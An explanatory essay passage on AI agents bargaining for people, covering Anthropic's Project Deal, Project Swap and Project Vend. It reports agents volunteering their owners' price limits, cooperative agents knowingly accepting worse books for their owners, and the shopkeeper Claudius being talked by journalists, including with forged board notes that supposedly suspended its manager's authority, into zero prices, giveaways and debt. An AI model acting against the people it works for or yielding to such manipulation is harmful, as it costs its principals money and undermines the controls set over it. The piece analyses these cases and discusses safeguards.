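The result for aggressive buyers is too imprecise to show that toughness doesn't help. The reported significance level implies that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus.

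People with the weaker model didn't notice that they were losing money. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had bought and sold for them. An owner whose agent reveals their limit would probably not notice the loss either. Rowan can see that the bike cost $65, but not what it would have cost if the agent hadn't disclosed the $100.

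Regulators could require AI agents to give their clients some protection. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare the agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers also suggest that agents may need certification and a test of whether they have understood the client. A duty to seek the best price might well forbid an agent to volunteer its client's maximum, but it needn't require the agent to lie.

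### Trading books without prices

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel held in September, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then negotiated who would take home which book. According to Colliander, 201 people took part.

No money changed hands, so an agent's limit was the least appealing book it would accept for its owner. The agents had only a rough idea of that limit. Participants separately ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their preferences. (The Chinese news site 凤凰网 writes that the agents received these rankings, but Anthropic describes them as a means of scoring.) The agents put 61 percent of the possible pairs of books in the same order as their owners did, compared with the 50 percent expected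 from guessing.

Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. This makes Schelling's idea of sending an agent that doesn't know the principal's real limit less useful, because an agent choosing among books has to know its owner's tastes and could reveal them.

Colliander reports that half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also told to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved results by roughly 0.12, about six times as much. 凤凰网 adds that some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that ranked lower for their owners so that everyone would get one.

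So cooperative agents did only slightly worse than ruthless ones, at least in a market where everyone was giving a book away. The 0.02 difference doesn't measure the value of being free to lie, because an agent can be ruthless and truthful, and Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to lie. Part of the difference may also have come from the cooperative agents' concessions, in which case it would shrink if everyone sent a ruthless agent.

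### A shopkeeper that gave in

The agents in both markets dealt only with other copies of Claude. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and dealt with people, many of whom were trying to trick it. In the first phase, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Claudius was no better at exploiting a customer's limit than at defending its own. Anthropic describes a customer who offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Like Rowan's agent, the customer had volunteered a high figure to a seller that didn't take advantage of it.

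For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, a record of what it had paid for its stock, and an AI manager named Seymour Cash. The manager insisted on approving all financial decisions and forbade prices with a margin under 50 percent. In principle, Claudius could then truthfully tell customers that it wasn't allowed to go lower. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

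Once customers learn that the manager says yes eight times out of nine, "I'd have to ask my manager" is likely to encourage them to keep asking. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks the two shared many weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that many of the models' problems came from training them to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. The same training might explain why agents in Project Deal volunteered their limits, though Anthropic didn't test that.

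Seymour Cash also gave away information about costs. When an engineer asked to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, it replied with the range of wholesale prices it had found, 50 to 80 cents a pound, and said it had picked 65 as the middle estimate. This gave anyone who wanted a lower price an argument for 50. The deal fell through only because another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

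The shop's worst giveaways came when it moved to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists dealt with Claudius and twice got it to cut every price to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended its manager's authority. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

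The journalists were testing the system and had far more patience than ordinary shoppers would. But they got Claudius to abandon the shop's lowest acceptable price without finding out what it was, so neither refusing to discuss the figure nor lying about it would have saved the stock. Anthropic had more success with procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A stricter version would put the minimum price in the payment software, where Claudius couldn't change it. Claudius could then truthfully say "I can't sell this below cost", whatever the customer had forged.
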